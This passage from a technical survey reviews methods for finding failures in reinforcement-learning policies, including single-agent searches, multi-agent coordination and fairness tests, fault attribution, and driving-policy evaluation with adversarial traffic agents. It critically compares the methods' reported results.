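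Σₜ P(episode ends at t) × P(failure if it ends at t)

An imagined episode might have a 30% chance of ending at step 40 and a 70% chance of ending at step 60. If the chance that the ending is a failure is 90% at step 40 and 10% at step 60, the episode's score is (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.34. The configuration's score is the average over the imagined episodes.

On the same three kinds of task, with equal numbers of simulator runs, the best searches using this score found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures than the strongest alternative. These counts exclude exact repeats of known failures, which could otherwise inflate the results of a search that starts from training failures. However, the imagined driver used for scoring is a copy learned from the training log, not the real policy. The imagined episode can also be wrong where the final policy acts differently from its earlier versions.

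### Joining episodes together

Zolfagharian and colleagues search over whole episodes instead of starting states. Their method, STARLA, runs the policy from random starting states, then uses a genetic algorithm to combine the resulting episodes. If two episodes pass through similar states, the algorithm can join the beginning of one to the end of the other. The joined episode is a possible new route to a failure, and creating it takes no simulation.

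Two states s₁ and s₂ count as similar if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where Q is the reward the policy's network expects from the action, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and d sets how coarse the grouping is. With d = 1 and two actions, Q-values of 4.2 and 7.9 fall into the same group as 4.8 and 7.1, since both pairs round up to 5 and 8.

The search favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, or a small gap between the probabilities of the policy's two most likely actions. A small gap means a slight change could make the policy choose differently. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, predicts the probability of failure from a list of the state groups that occur in the episode. The forest learns from the same random episodes and from some recorded during the policy's training.

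This predictor's accuracy depends heavily on the grouping. In Cart Pole, it was 63% with 195,073 groups, 97% with 1,035 and 77% with four. These figures are not comparable with Indago's, because STARLA's predictor receives the whole episode, including its end, while Indago has to predict the outcome from the start alone. In Cart Pole, a failure meant that the cart left its track, so an episode containing states at the very edge of the track is easy to classify.

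A joined episode may be impossible, so STARLA runs the promising ones at the end. If the policy chooses an action that differs from the plan, STARLA replaces the policy's observation with the planned state. If the policy still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the replacement as similar to sensor noise. In Cart Pole, 94% of the replaced states had a cosine distance below 0.25 from the originals. But cosine distance compares only the proportions between numbers, so a cart that is twice as far from the centre, moving twice as fast, with twice the tilt, has a distance of zero from the original. Some of the failures may therefore depend on altered observations that would not occur in an ordinary run.

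STARLA needs access to training episodes and the policy's Q-values. Its designers call this "data-box" access, while Lin and colleagues class the method as white-box. A supplier who reveals only the policy's actions would not provide enough to run STARLA. Q-values can also help to select tests for several cooperating agents.

The experiments covered Cart Pole and a version of Mountain Car in which crossing the left border is a failure. With the initial random episodes included in the budget, the results were:

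| Task | Episodes run | Failures found by STARLA | Failures found by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found 25% more failures in Cart Pole and 11% more in Mountain Car. But these policies failed 33% and 13% of the time under random testing, so a tester had little need for a predictor to find failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that failures were common because the standard rewards did little to discourage them, and they expect far fewer in real systems. Their results don't show how well STARLA would work when failures are that rare.

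### Starting with the hardest cases

Lin and colleagues' method, PRT, uses no training data. Instead, a person specifies the value of each number in the test case that makes the task hardest. In Cart Pole, the hardest starts have the cart far from the centre and moving fast with the pole tilted, so all the values are at the edges of their ranges. In Mountain Car, the hardest start has the car at rest in the valley, so the values are near the middle of their ranges.

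PRT spreads its tests evenly but tries the hard values early. It builds each test case one number at a time. In a step called dimension reduction, it finds the largest gap between tested values in each dimension and picks the dimension with the largest gap. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The midpoint between 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.2 from the nearest test, whereas 1 is 0.3 away, so the next value will be close to 1. Edges have an advantage because they have a neighbour on only one side. If the hardest values are in the middle, a simple formula swaps the middle with the edges.

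The next step, local recombination, keeps only the earlier tests that are close to the new value in that dimension. PRT then looks for the largest gap among those tests in the remaining dimensions. It does this to find untried combinations, such as high speed with a large tilt, even if earlier tests have tried each value separately. With n earlier tests and M dimensions, each step keeps a fraction (n + 1)^(−1/M) of the tests. For example, with 99 tests and two dimensions, it keeps the nearest tenth.

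Generating N test cases takes time proportional to MN², so twice as many tests take four times as long. PRT chooses tests without running the policy or training a model. Lin and colleagues compared it with random testing and four other methods on policies that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests. CureFuzz is the curiosity-driven fuzzer mentioned earlier, QD searches for varied behaviour, and G-Model generates tests with a diffusion model. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions.

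| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

In Cart Pole, every passing episode earns the same reward, so falling rewards cannot guide a fuzzer towards failures. In Lunar Lander, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that failures clustered in one corner of the range, and their own fuzzers did no better than random testing. PRT's preference for edges suits this clustering.

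PRT lost the comparison in Mountain Car, where the failures were some distance from the expected position and surrounded by low rewards. However, MDPFuzz's figure of 96 excludes the 2,000 passing episodes it used as seeds. At this policy's failure rate, 2,000 random episodes would have a 67% chance of exposing a failure before the fuzzing began.

In Humanoid, PRT's lead over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant. The preference for edges may help less in 47 dimensions, because nearly every random start is already close to some edge. All 47 numbers fall within the middle 90% of their ranges in only 0.7% of random starts.

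PRT is also difficult to apply to driving because it needs a hardest value for each number separately, and the most dangerous position for one car depends on where the others are. Lin and colleagues suggest adding vehicles to make CARLA harder, but that gives no guidance on where to put them.

### Where failures cluster and what a predictor overlooks

Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of policies trained with eight different algorithms, using up to 100,000 tests in each case. In Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, the failures formed blocks in or near the regions where the team expected them, whichever algorithm had trained the policy. This suggests that much of the danger comes from the task, which would explain why the failures of an early version of a policy help to predict those of a later version. But the team generated the tests with PRT, which favours regions they expected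 to be dangerous. They did not map Humanoid, where even two values per dimension would require about 10¹⁴ tests.

The maps also contained isolated failures far from the blocks. PRT can find these only by spreading its tests evenly, and a predictor would need a similar failure to learn from. Eniser and colleagues showed that a policy can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. Such a failure is good evidence of a policy fault, because passing the harder test shows that the easier one was solvable. However, a search that tries the hardest starts first will reach the easier test late.

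A predictor trained on past failures can also give a low score to a start that the policy once handled but no longer does, like the 20 in Parking. It may also be unreliable in conditions that never occurred in training. If the policy never trained in fog, for example, the predictor has no failures in fog to learn from. *DreamTest* ranked failures better than its rivals did on unseen parking spaces and on roads with more curves, but these were extensions of familiar tasks. Training other drivers to provoke crashes doesn't depend on past failures, though it tests the policy against unusual traffic.

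The search won't correct these errors by itself, because the tester never runs the starts with low scores. If the tester retrains the predictor on the search results, most of the new examples will come from regions the predictor had already rated as dangerous. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided estimate, which at worst doubles the number of episodes.

A smaller random share gives some protection, depending on how common the missed failures are. Suppose a tester reserves 200 of 1,000 episodes for random starts. If the predictor has missed failures that affect 0.5% of all starts, those 200 episodes have a 63% chance of exposing at least one. If it has missed failures as rare as the humanoid's falls, one in 110,000, the chance is about 0.2%.

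## Failures among several learned agents

The searches described so far mostly target the mistakes of a single policy. When several policies act in the same environment, they can fail together even though none would have failed alone. A tester who finds such a failure still has to work out which policy to change, if any.

### One low score, several causes

Gross and colleagues call a failure a coordination failure if the agents' choices don't fit together, although each agent could have acted well by itself. Suppose two delivery robots start midway between two doors that are ten metres apart, and they have to cover both doors. The team reward is minus the sum of the distances from each door to its nearest robot, so one robot at each door scores 0. If both robots go to the left door, the team scores −10, because the right door is ten metres from both.

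Several causes can produce that score. A tester could tell them apart by parking one robot at the left door and watching where the other goes.

| Cause | Team reward | Behaviour when the partner is parked at the left door |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots work properly but choose the left door at the same moment | −10 | Either robot goes to the right door |
| The second robot never learned to turn right | −10 | The second robot still goes left |
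| A tester has mirrored the second robot's camera image | −10 | The second robot goes left until the tester restores the image |

The first row is a coordination failure, the second is one agent's error, and the third is a failure under perturbed observations. The robots finish in the same places each time, so neither the reward nor the final positions reveal the cause.

An outcome can be unfair even when the score isn't low. If one robot stands at each door but every parcel arrives at the left door, the team scores 0 while the robot there does all the carrying.

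The formal definition also requires each agent to act greedily, that is, to take the action to which it assigns the highest Q-value. This excludes very little, since even a robot that never learned to turn right takes the action it rates highest. It is more useful to ask how each agent would have done with a reliable partner.

Because Gross and colleagues use a reward threshold as their oracle, they claim only to find low rewards, whatever the cause.

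### Comparing what the agents expect

Their method, DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), selects which starting states are worth running. Agents trained on a shared reward should expect roughly the same total from the same situation. If their expectations differ widely, they may be about to work at cross purposes. Agent i's expectation is the highest Q-value it gives to any action a after observing oᵢ:

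mᵢ = maxₐ Qᵢ(oᵢ, a)

The total disagreement at state s is the sum of the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |mᵢ − mⱼ|, over all pairs i < j

If three agents' networks predict 100, 90 and 20, D is 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. DisQ selects a starting state if D exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, the tester runs 25 episodes, records D at the start of each, and uses the 90th percentile. Checking a new starting state then takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

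DisQ needs another method to propose starting states. With random testing, it passes roughly one in ten. With a genetic algorithm, it assigns the worst possible fitness to any start without a large disagreement, so the search drops that start. Calibration on 25 episodes is imprecise. When Gross and colleagues simulated the calibration repeatedly, an average of 12.8% of starts passed, but the share ranged from 4.4% to 24.6% even after excluding the most extreme tenth of the results.

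Disagreement can also be harmless. Each agent sees only part of the state, so two agents with perfect estimates can still expect different total rewards. In Speaker Listener, for example, only the speaker knows which landmark is the goal. When all agents share one network, they can disagree only because their observations differ.

Gross and colleagues ran experiments in four games: Speaker Listener, Coin Collector, Knight Wizard Zombies, and Simple Spread with two to six agents. They tested teams whose agents shared one network and teams whose agents had separate networks. They limited each method to 1,000 episodes, including those DisQ skipped, and repeated every experiment 25 times. The table shows the totals for Speaker Listener with separate networks.

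| Method | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random testing with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic algorithm with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

The threshold sets the failure rate for random testing at 5%. DisQ and the genetic algorithm each roughly doubled that rate, and combining them more than quadrupled it. The genetic algorithm alone still found the largest number of failures, so DisQ is worth using mainly when episodes are slow to run.

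This was one of DisQ's best results. In Simple Spread, adding it to the genetic algorithm had mixed effects on the failure rate:

| Number of agents | Shared network, genetic algorithm | Shared network, with DisQ | Separate networks, genetic algorithm | Separate networks, with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7% | 7.6% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 5.9% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
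| 5 | 19.2% | 22.0% | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

DisQ raised the rate for five of the ten teams and lowered it for the other five. It helped random testing more consistently, raising the rate for nine of the ten teams, but never above 8.5%.

In Knight Wizard Zombies, DisQ made no useful difference. The wizard has little to contribute at the start, so early cooperation hardly affects the result. The disagreement never exceeded the threshold in 85% of the failures with a shared network and 63% of those with separate networks.

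### When disagreement is informative

Gross and colleagues also tested policies at different stages of training on Simple Spread with two agents. With separate networks, the genetic algorithm found lower rewards without DisQ for policies trained for up to 4,000 steps, but found lower rewards with DisQ for those trained for 8,000 steps or more. They attribute the earlier result to undertrained networks estimating rewards badly, which makes disagreement between them uninformative.

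The results for a shared network fit this explanation less well. Random testing with DisQ had a failure rate of 7.9% after 100 training steps, between 2.7% and 4.4% at the next five stages, and 7.7% after 100 million steps. The estimates should have been worst after 100 steps, yet DisQ worked as well then as at the end.

Many disagreements also appear too late for DisQ to use. In another set of 5,000 episodes with separate networks, only 22% of the failures had a large disagreement at the start, while another 60% developed one later. A tester who monitored D throughout each episode and raised an alarm when it exceeded λ would catch 82% of the failures, but would also flag 38% of the episodes that passed. Since most episodes pass, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. Monitoring would not help with a shared network, because failures and passes exceeded λ about equally often.

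The collision counts from random episodes also roughly indicate how many low rewards involve poor coordination. In Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of the failures and 21.7% of the other episodes, a much wider gap than with a shared network. In Speaker Listener, the listener finished nearest to a wrong landmark in about 99% of the failures and 64% of the other episodes.

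These events don't establish the cause either. A collision may be one agent's mistake. A listener at the wrong landmark may have misread a clear message or received a useless one. The two agents developed their signals together in training, so it may be impossible to tell which was wrong. The counts also come from random episodes, so they don't show whether the failures DisQ selected involved more miscommunication than usual.

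In one failure that the team inspected, the disagreement between the agents may explain little of the outcome. Their estimates differed by 4.5, above the threshold of 3.79, but both were about −40, and the episode ended with a reward of −83. The estimates were therefore much closer to each other than to the result. Discounting may account for part of the gap between the estimates and the reward, because it makes later penalties count for less in a Q-value.

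### Interfering with actions and observations

MASTest and RTCA look for failures by disturbing the agents. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MASTest, which changes agents' actions at critical states. MASTest also favours episodes that differ from earlier ones in what individual agents do and in how the team behaves.

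Wang and Xie (2026) explain in *FairTest* that MASTest treats a state as critical if earlier episodes often went wrong there. To compare teamwork, it represents each episode as a graph based on the agents' trajectories and measures the distance between graphs. It can therefore detect differences in how the agents interacted that a method treating the team as one large policy could miss.

Ma and colleagues tested it on Coop Navi and on StarCraft II, a video game in which groups of units fight each other. The average distance between the failures it found was 30% to 104% greater than with other methods in Coop Navi and 74% to 370% greater in StarCraft II. It also found 71% to 300% more failure patterns in Coop Navi and 50% to 500% more in StarCraft II.

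A failure that follows a forced wrong turn doesn't prove that the robot would ever have made that turn by itself. The tester could check this by searching for an undisturbed episode that reaches the same situation.

As Gross and colleagues describe it, Zhou and Liu's RTCA disturbs observations instead. It first uses differential evolution, a search that builds new candidates from the differences between old ones, to choose which agents to disturb and to find the joint action that would harm the team most. It then adds noise to those agents' observations to push them towards that action. This helps a developer find out which agents' sensors the team depends on most. But like the mirrored camera, it tests the team's tolerance of bad input.

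### A football team against weaker versions of itself

TiZero plays Google Research Football, a simulator of eleven-a-side matches, with ten learned players and a goalkeeper controlled by the game. It trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and played far better than earlier learned teams. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for positions from which weaker teams would do better than TiZero.

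Their method, MADRID, measures regret, which is how much better another policy would have done from the same start. The best possible policy is unknown, so the team used 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three bots that came with the game. For reference policy R and TiZero T,

regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

Here V(A, B) is team A's average result against team B from the chosen start. A goal by A counts as 1, a goal by B as −1, and no goal as 0. TiZero is the opponent in both terms, so the terms differ only in which team plays against it. If the reference policy always scores, TiZero never does, and neither concedes, the regret is 1.

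A starting position consists of the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each starting position to the cell containing the ball. For each cell and reference policy, it stores the position with the highest regret so far. It repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and ball slightly at random, and estimates the new position's regret from four repetitions of a game lasting at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match. The new position replaces the one stored in its cell if its regret is higher. Keeping a separate record for each cell prevents the search from spending all its time on one weakness near one goal.

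On random starts, TiZero did slightly better on average than the reference policies. On the starts MADRID found, a weaker policy outperformed it about 90% of the time and scored against it about 70% of the time. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes scored own goals. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block instead of tackling, so a slow-moving opponent could walk past three of them and score.

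Regret helps to show that these failures were avoidable, since another team did better from the same position. But four repetitions are few. Suppose that, from some starting position, each team scores in half its games and there are no other goals. The true regret is zero, but in about one of every 256 comparisons the reference policy will score in all four of its games and TiZero in none. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison with fresh runs, as with Eniser and colleagues' probability estimates.

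The comparison also replaces the whole team, so regret alone isn't enough to identify which players were at fault. Shooting into one's own goal is a single player's mistake, but an offside pass involves two players, because the passer could have kept the ball and the receiver could have moved back. In these tests, the search may have placed the receiver offside. Samvelyan and colleagues identified the kinds of error by watching the episodes.

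### Unequal shares of the reward

Wang and Xie test for episodes in which some agents earn much less than their teammates. They measure this with Jain's fairness index. If agent i earns xᵢ and there are N agents, the index is

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (N × Σ xᵢ²)

The index equals 1 if all agents earn the same amount and 1/N if one of the N agents earns everything. If three agents earn 1, 1 and 0, it is about 0.67. An episode fails if the index is at or below a threshold. Wang and Xie use 0.80 for Simple Spread and for Predator-Prey, where three predators chase one prey. They use 0.67 for Level-Based Foraging, where agents with different abilities collect food.

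A low index doesn't always indicate a defect. Predators lose reward in proportion to their distance from the prey, so one that usefully hangs back to block an escape route earns less. The index also depends on how well the whole team does. If the predators lose 1, 1 and 10, the index is 0.47 and the episode fails. If they lose 11, 11 and 20, the differences between them are the same but the index is 0.92, so the episode passes even though every predator did worse. A developer should therefore decide which inequalities matter before counting them as failures.

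The search method, FairTest, adapts STARLA's technique of joining episodes at similar states, but requires the states to be similar for every agent. It also returns the simulator to the middle of an episode, changes the agents' positions and speeds, and runs the policies from there. It favours episodes that its predictor classifies as unfair and episodes in which the policies' chosen actions scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

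The mid-episode changes cause the same problem as moving a truck between two frames of a drive. If the tester moves a predator away from the prey, the predator's low reward is partly due to the move.

The table shows the average number of failures over ten runs for agents that learned independently. GMT generates starting states with a diffusion model.

| Game | Random testing | GMT | MASTest | STARLA | FairTest |
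|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 84 | 546 | 1 | 39 | 1,127 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4,702 | 6,576 | 4,323 | 2,304 | 20,592 |
| Predator-Prey | 883 | 499 | 50 | 202 | 4,523 |

FairTest also found the most failures when agents had trained with QMIX, which combines their Q-values into a team value during training. MASTest's low counts are weak evidence against the method, because Ma and colleagues didn't design it to look for unfairness.

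A more serious problem with the comparison is the episode budget. Wang and Xie give every method 18,000 episodes per run, but FairTest's count for Level-Based Foraging is higher. They also describe running 7,500 random candidates in each of three rounds before the main search, and the budget apparently excludes these 22,500 episodes.

If so, FairTest ran about 40,500 episodes. In that many episodes, random testing at its usual rate would find about 190 failures in Simple Spread, 10,600 in Level-Based Foraging and 2,000 in Predator-Prey, still far fewer than FairTest. But GMT would find about 1,230 in Simple Spread, slightly more than FairTest.

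The near-perfect accuracy of FairTest's predictor is also less impressive than it sounds, because its inputs include each agent's total reward, from which a tester can calculate the fairness index exactly. For the independent learners in Predator-Prey, the area under the predictor's receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.997 with the reward information and 0.882 without it.

### Finding the agent where a failure began

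After finding a team failure, a developer may want to know which agent caused it. The first agent to behave strangely may only be reacting to another. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for the agent where the failure began, which they call "Patient-0".

Their method first looks for the agent whose policy became unstable earliest. For each agent, it takes the action the policy currently prefers and calculates the cost J = −log π(a | o), where π(a | o) is the probability of that action given the observation o. It then changes the observation by a small amount η and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction:

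L = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η]

Suppose the preferred action has a probability of 0.90, so the cost J is about 0.11. A straight-line approximation predicts that J will be 0.12 after a small change in what the agent sees, but the probability actually drops to 0.61 and J rises to 0.49. The difference of 0.37 shows that a small change can sharply alter the agent's choice. The method compares L with its normal range in fault-free episodes and flags the first agent whose L leaves that range.

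The second stage checks whether another agent caused the instability. It uses a critic, a network that estimates how good everyone's actions are for a given agent. From the critic, the method calculates how strongly agent j's action affects agent i, and whether the effect grows as j's action changes further. With g for the first derivatives of agent i's cost with respect to j's action and H for the second derivatives, the test is whether

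D = gᵀHg

is positive. If it is, small deviations by j can become large problems for i. The method adds up j's recent instability at the steps where D was positive, giving later steps more weight. It moves from the flagged agent to the teammate with the highest total and repeats the process until no teammate has a significant influence or the trail would loop back.

In one five-agent Simple Spread example, Shefin and colleagues interfered with agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first stage of their method flagged agent 1 at step 7, and the second stage correctly traced the problem back to agent 3. The full evaluation used 500 episodes for each Simple Spread team size and 100 episodes of StarCraft II. The researchers forced one agent to take bad actions in each episode, so they knew which agent the method should identify. MADDPG and HATRPO are two methods of training the agents.

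| Game | Training method | First stage correct | Correct after tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% |

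Most of the accuracy comes from the first stage. In StarCraft II with MADDPG, the second stage reportedly corrected 71% of the cases in which the wrong agent was flagged first. If those cases were the only errors, accuracy should have risen to about 95%, but it reached 88.2%. The second stage may also have overturned some correct answers.

Shefin and colleagues tested the measure of influence separately by forcing the same bad action at moments of high and low estimated influence. In Simple Spread, the action led to longer instability at the high-influence moment in 71% to 82% of the pairs. In StarCraft II, the figures were 55% and 60%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

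All of these failures began with one agent taking bad actions, and the method assumes a single source. The failure in which both robots chose the left door has no Patient-0, because neither robot deviated first and a change by either would have prevented it. A method that always identifies one agent as the source could lead the developer to retrain a policy that may be no worse than its partner's.

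A tester who can return to a saved state could check for this by changing one agent's action at a time and rerunning the episode. If only one agent's change prevents the failure, that agent is a reasonable place to start. If changing either agent's action prevents it, the developer could retrain them together or give them a rule for who goes where. But a teammate can sometimes make up for a faulty agent. If one robot can only turn left, the other can prevent the failure by going right, so the tester should also repeat the parking test.

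### Larger teams and other kinds of agent

The number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the team. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 combinations and six have 15,625. TiZero's ten players, with 19 actions each, have about six trillion. DisQ's experiments used at most six agents, and its gains with six were small. FairTest's experiments used three. MADRID handled the full football team because it treats the team as a black box, but it needs other policies that can sometimes outplay the one under test.

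DisQ also needs a separate Q-value for each of an agent's actions, which Q-learning provides. Agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO output action probabilities instead. These can't replace Q-values, because two agents can assign the same probabilities to their actions while expecting very different rewards. MAPPO and COMA normally train the whole team with one critic, so there are no separate expected rewards to compare. MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, but each critic rates the whole team's joint action. Gross and colleagues suggest comparing the critics' ratings of the same joint action, but they haven't tested this.

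DisQ would also be harder to apply to road traffic. It treats disagreement between its agents' predictions of total reward as a warning because the agents share a reward. Cars on separate journeys don't share a reward, so a car with a clear road and a car stuck behind a lorry should predict different totals even if they cooperate perfectly.

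## Driving systems trained by imitation and by reinforcement

Developers usually train a driving policy as a single driver, by imitation or reinforcement. A policy trained by imitation can match recorded human drivers closely and still crash, because the recordings don't cover the situations its own mistakes lead to.

### How small errors add up

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse than the expert an imitation policy can do. Let ε be the share of the expert's own situations in which the policy makes a mistake, meaning that it chooses a different action. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

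T²ε

Until its first mistake, the car is in situations the expert also met, so the chance of a mistake averages at most ε per step. The mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway over the centre line. The policy has no examples from there and may do badly at every remaining step, for a total penalty of up to T. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, so the expected penalty is at most T × ε × T.

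Suppose the policy makes one mistake per 1,000 situations. The limit is then 10 bad steps for a 100-step episode and 40 for a 200-step episode. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2. With one mistake per 100 situations, the limit for 100 steps is 100, so the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that drives badly from start to finish.

That is the worst case. If a policy always recovers within u steps of a mistake, it takes at most about uTε extra bad steps, which grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. With u = 5 and one mistake per 1,000 situations, that is half a bad step in every 100 steps. Pang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning driver never crashed after a single forced steering error. A reinforcement-learning policy makes many mistakes during training and has to learn to recover from them, whereas careful human drivers rarely stray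 far, so their recordings contain few recoveries to copy.

### Log replay and closed-loop scores

Log replay is an open-loop test that measures the distance between the policy's planned path and the path a human driver took in a recorded drive. It is inexpensive and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. It can also penalise good driving. If the recorded driver overtook a parked van and the policy plans to wait behind it, the error is large even though both choices are safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists such penalties among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

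A policy can also do well in log replay without any information about the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, yet equalled the best methods on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. This is possible because most cars keep moving in roughly the same way over the next few seconds.

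Wang and colleagues compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same methods. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. Among seven methods, UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 would mean a smaller error always went with a higher score. Recalculating it from their table gives about −0.14. With seven methods, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

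NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks a planned path of four seconds for danger instead of comparing it with a human's. The other vehicles still follow their recorded paths. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC and DAC fall, to zero in the worst case, if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. The remaining terms measure time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. Eight methods had results on both benchmarks:

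| Method | NAVSIM score | Collision term (NC) | Progress term (EP) | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
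| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the two overall scores is 0.90, although with eight methods the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Progress alone correlates at 0.83 with the driving score, and the collision term at only 0.45. The collision terms are all close to 100, so they do little to distinguish the methods.

SafeDrive has the best collision term but comes fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the fifth place to its caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise a car for driving too slowly. But they also say that they took these driving scores from the version of the rules that reports speed separately, so slow driving should not have lowered them.

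Even a strong correlation of this kind shows only that NAVSIM can rank methods. Testers looking for failures need to know the situations in which a method crashes, and the correlation doesn't show that NAVSIM identifies those. The scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one policy. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failure rates within one family of networks, but not across families.

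Some benchmarks mix the two kinds of test. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the policy drives a simulated car and receives simulated sensor data, while the other vehicles repeat trajectories recorded from real traffic. The policy's errors can add up, but the other vehicles don't react to what it does. If the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind may hit its car.

### Guiding a search when training used no reward

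When a tester guides a search with the simulator's reward, as Pang and colleagues did for their imitation driver, the penalties in that reward affect which failures the search finds.

Bench2Drive's penalties show how a search for the lowest score can favor a minor failure over a serious one. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies a car's score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. In the stricter version of the rules, each infraction for driving too slowly also multiplies the score by 0.7. A car that finishes its route but twice drives too slowly therefore scores 49, while one that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, so the search would keep the slow car.

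A tester looking for collisions can avoid this by using distance to other road users as the search score. A tester checking several requirements can score each one separately. Testers have used both kinds of score to train other road users to provoke failures.

### Training other road users to cause a crash

Here the tester trains a second policy, the adversary, which controls part of the traffic and earns reward for bringing the tested car close to failure. Unlike a search over starting states, the adversary can react to the tested car during the episode.

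Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), used one adversary on a straight motorway. It drove the car in front, and the tested policy followed, aiming to stay two seconds behind. Every 40 milliseconds, the adversary chose an acceleration between −6 and 2 metres per second squared. Its reward was

min(1/h, 100)

where h is the headway, the gap between the cars divided by the follower's speed. A headway of two seconds earns 0.5 and a headway of a tenth of a second earns 10.

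The team tested two followers, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement. For each follower and each range of speeds, they trained five adversaries for 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes. The table shows the average number of collisions per adversary.

| Speed range of the car in front (m/s) | Imitation follower | Reinforcement-learning follower |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 0 |
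| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Over 100,000 episodes with adversaries, the imitation follower crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning follower 16 times. In ten hours of earlier tests with manually designed manoeuvres, neither had crashed, and the imitation follower had kept the safer distance, with a minimum headway of 1.74 seconds against 1.11. The adversaries revealed that the imitation follower accelerated to close the gap whenever the headway exceeded two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking.

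The 16 crashes don't establish how safe the reinforcement-learning follower is. With speeds of 17 to 35 metres per second, the first crash came after an average of 2,451 of the 2,500 episodes, so longer training might have produced many more. Each adversary also tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, so a tester needs several adversaries to find several weaknesses.

DeepCollision, described in *Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions* (2023), uses deep Q-learning to choose settings for the tested car's wider environment, with a reward based on the probability of a collision. Four trained versions were significantly better at generating collisions than random choice or a greedy method. The best interval between changes to these settings depended on the road layout.

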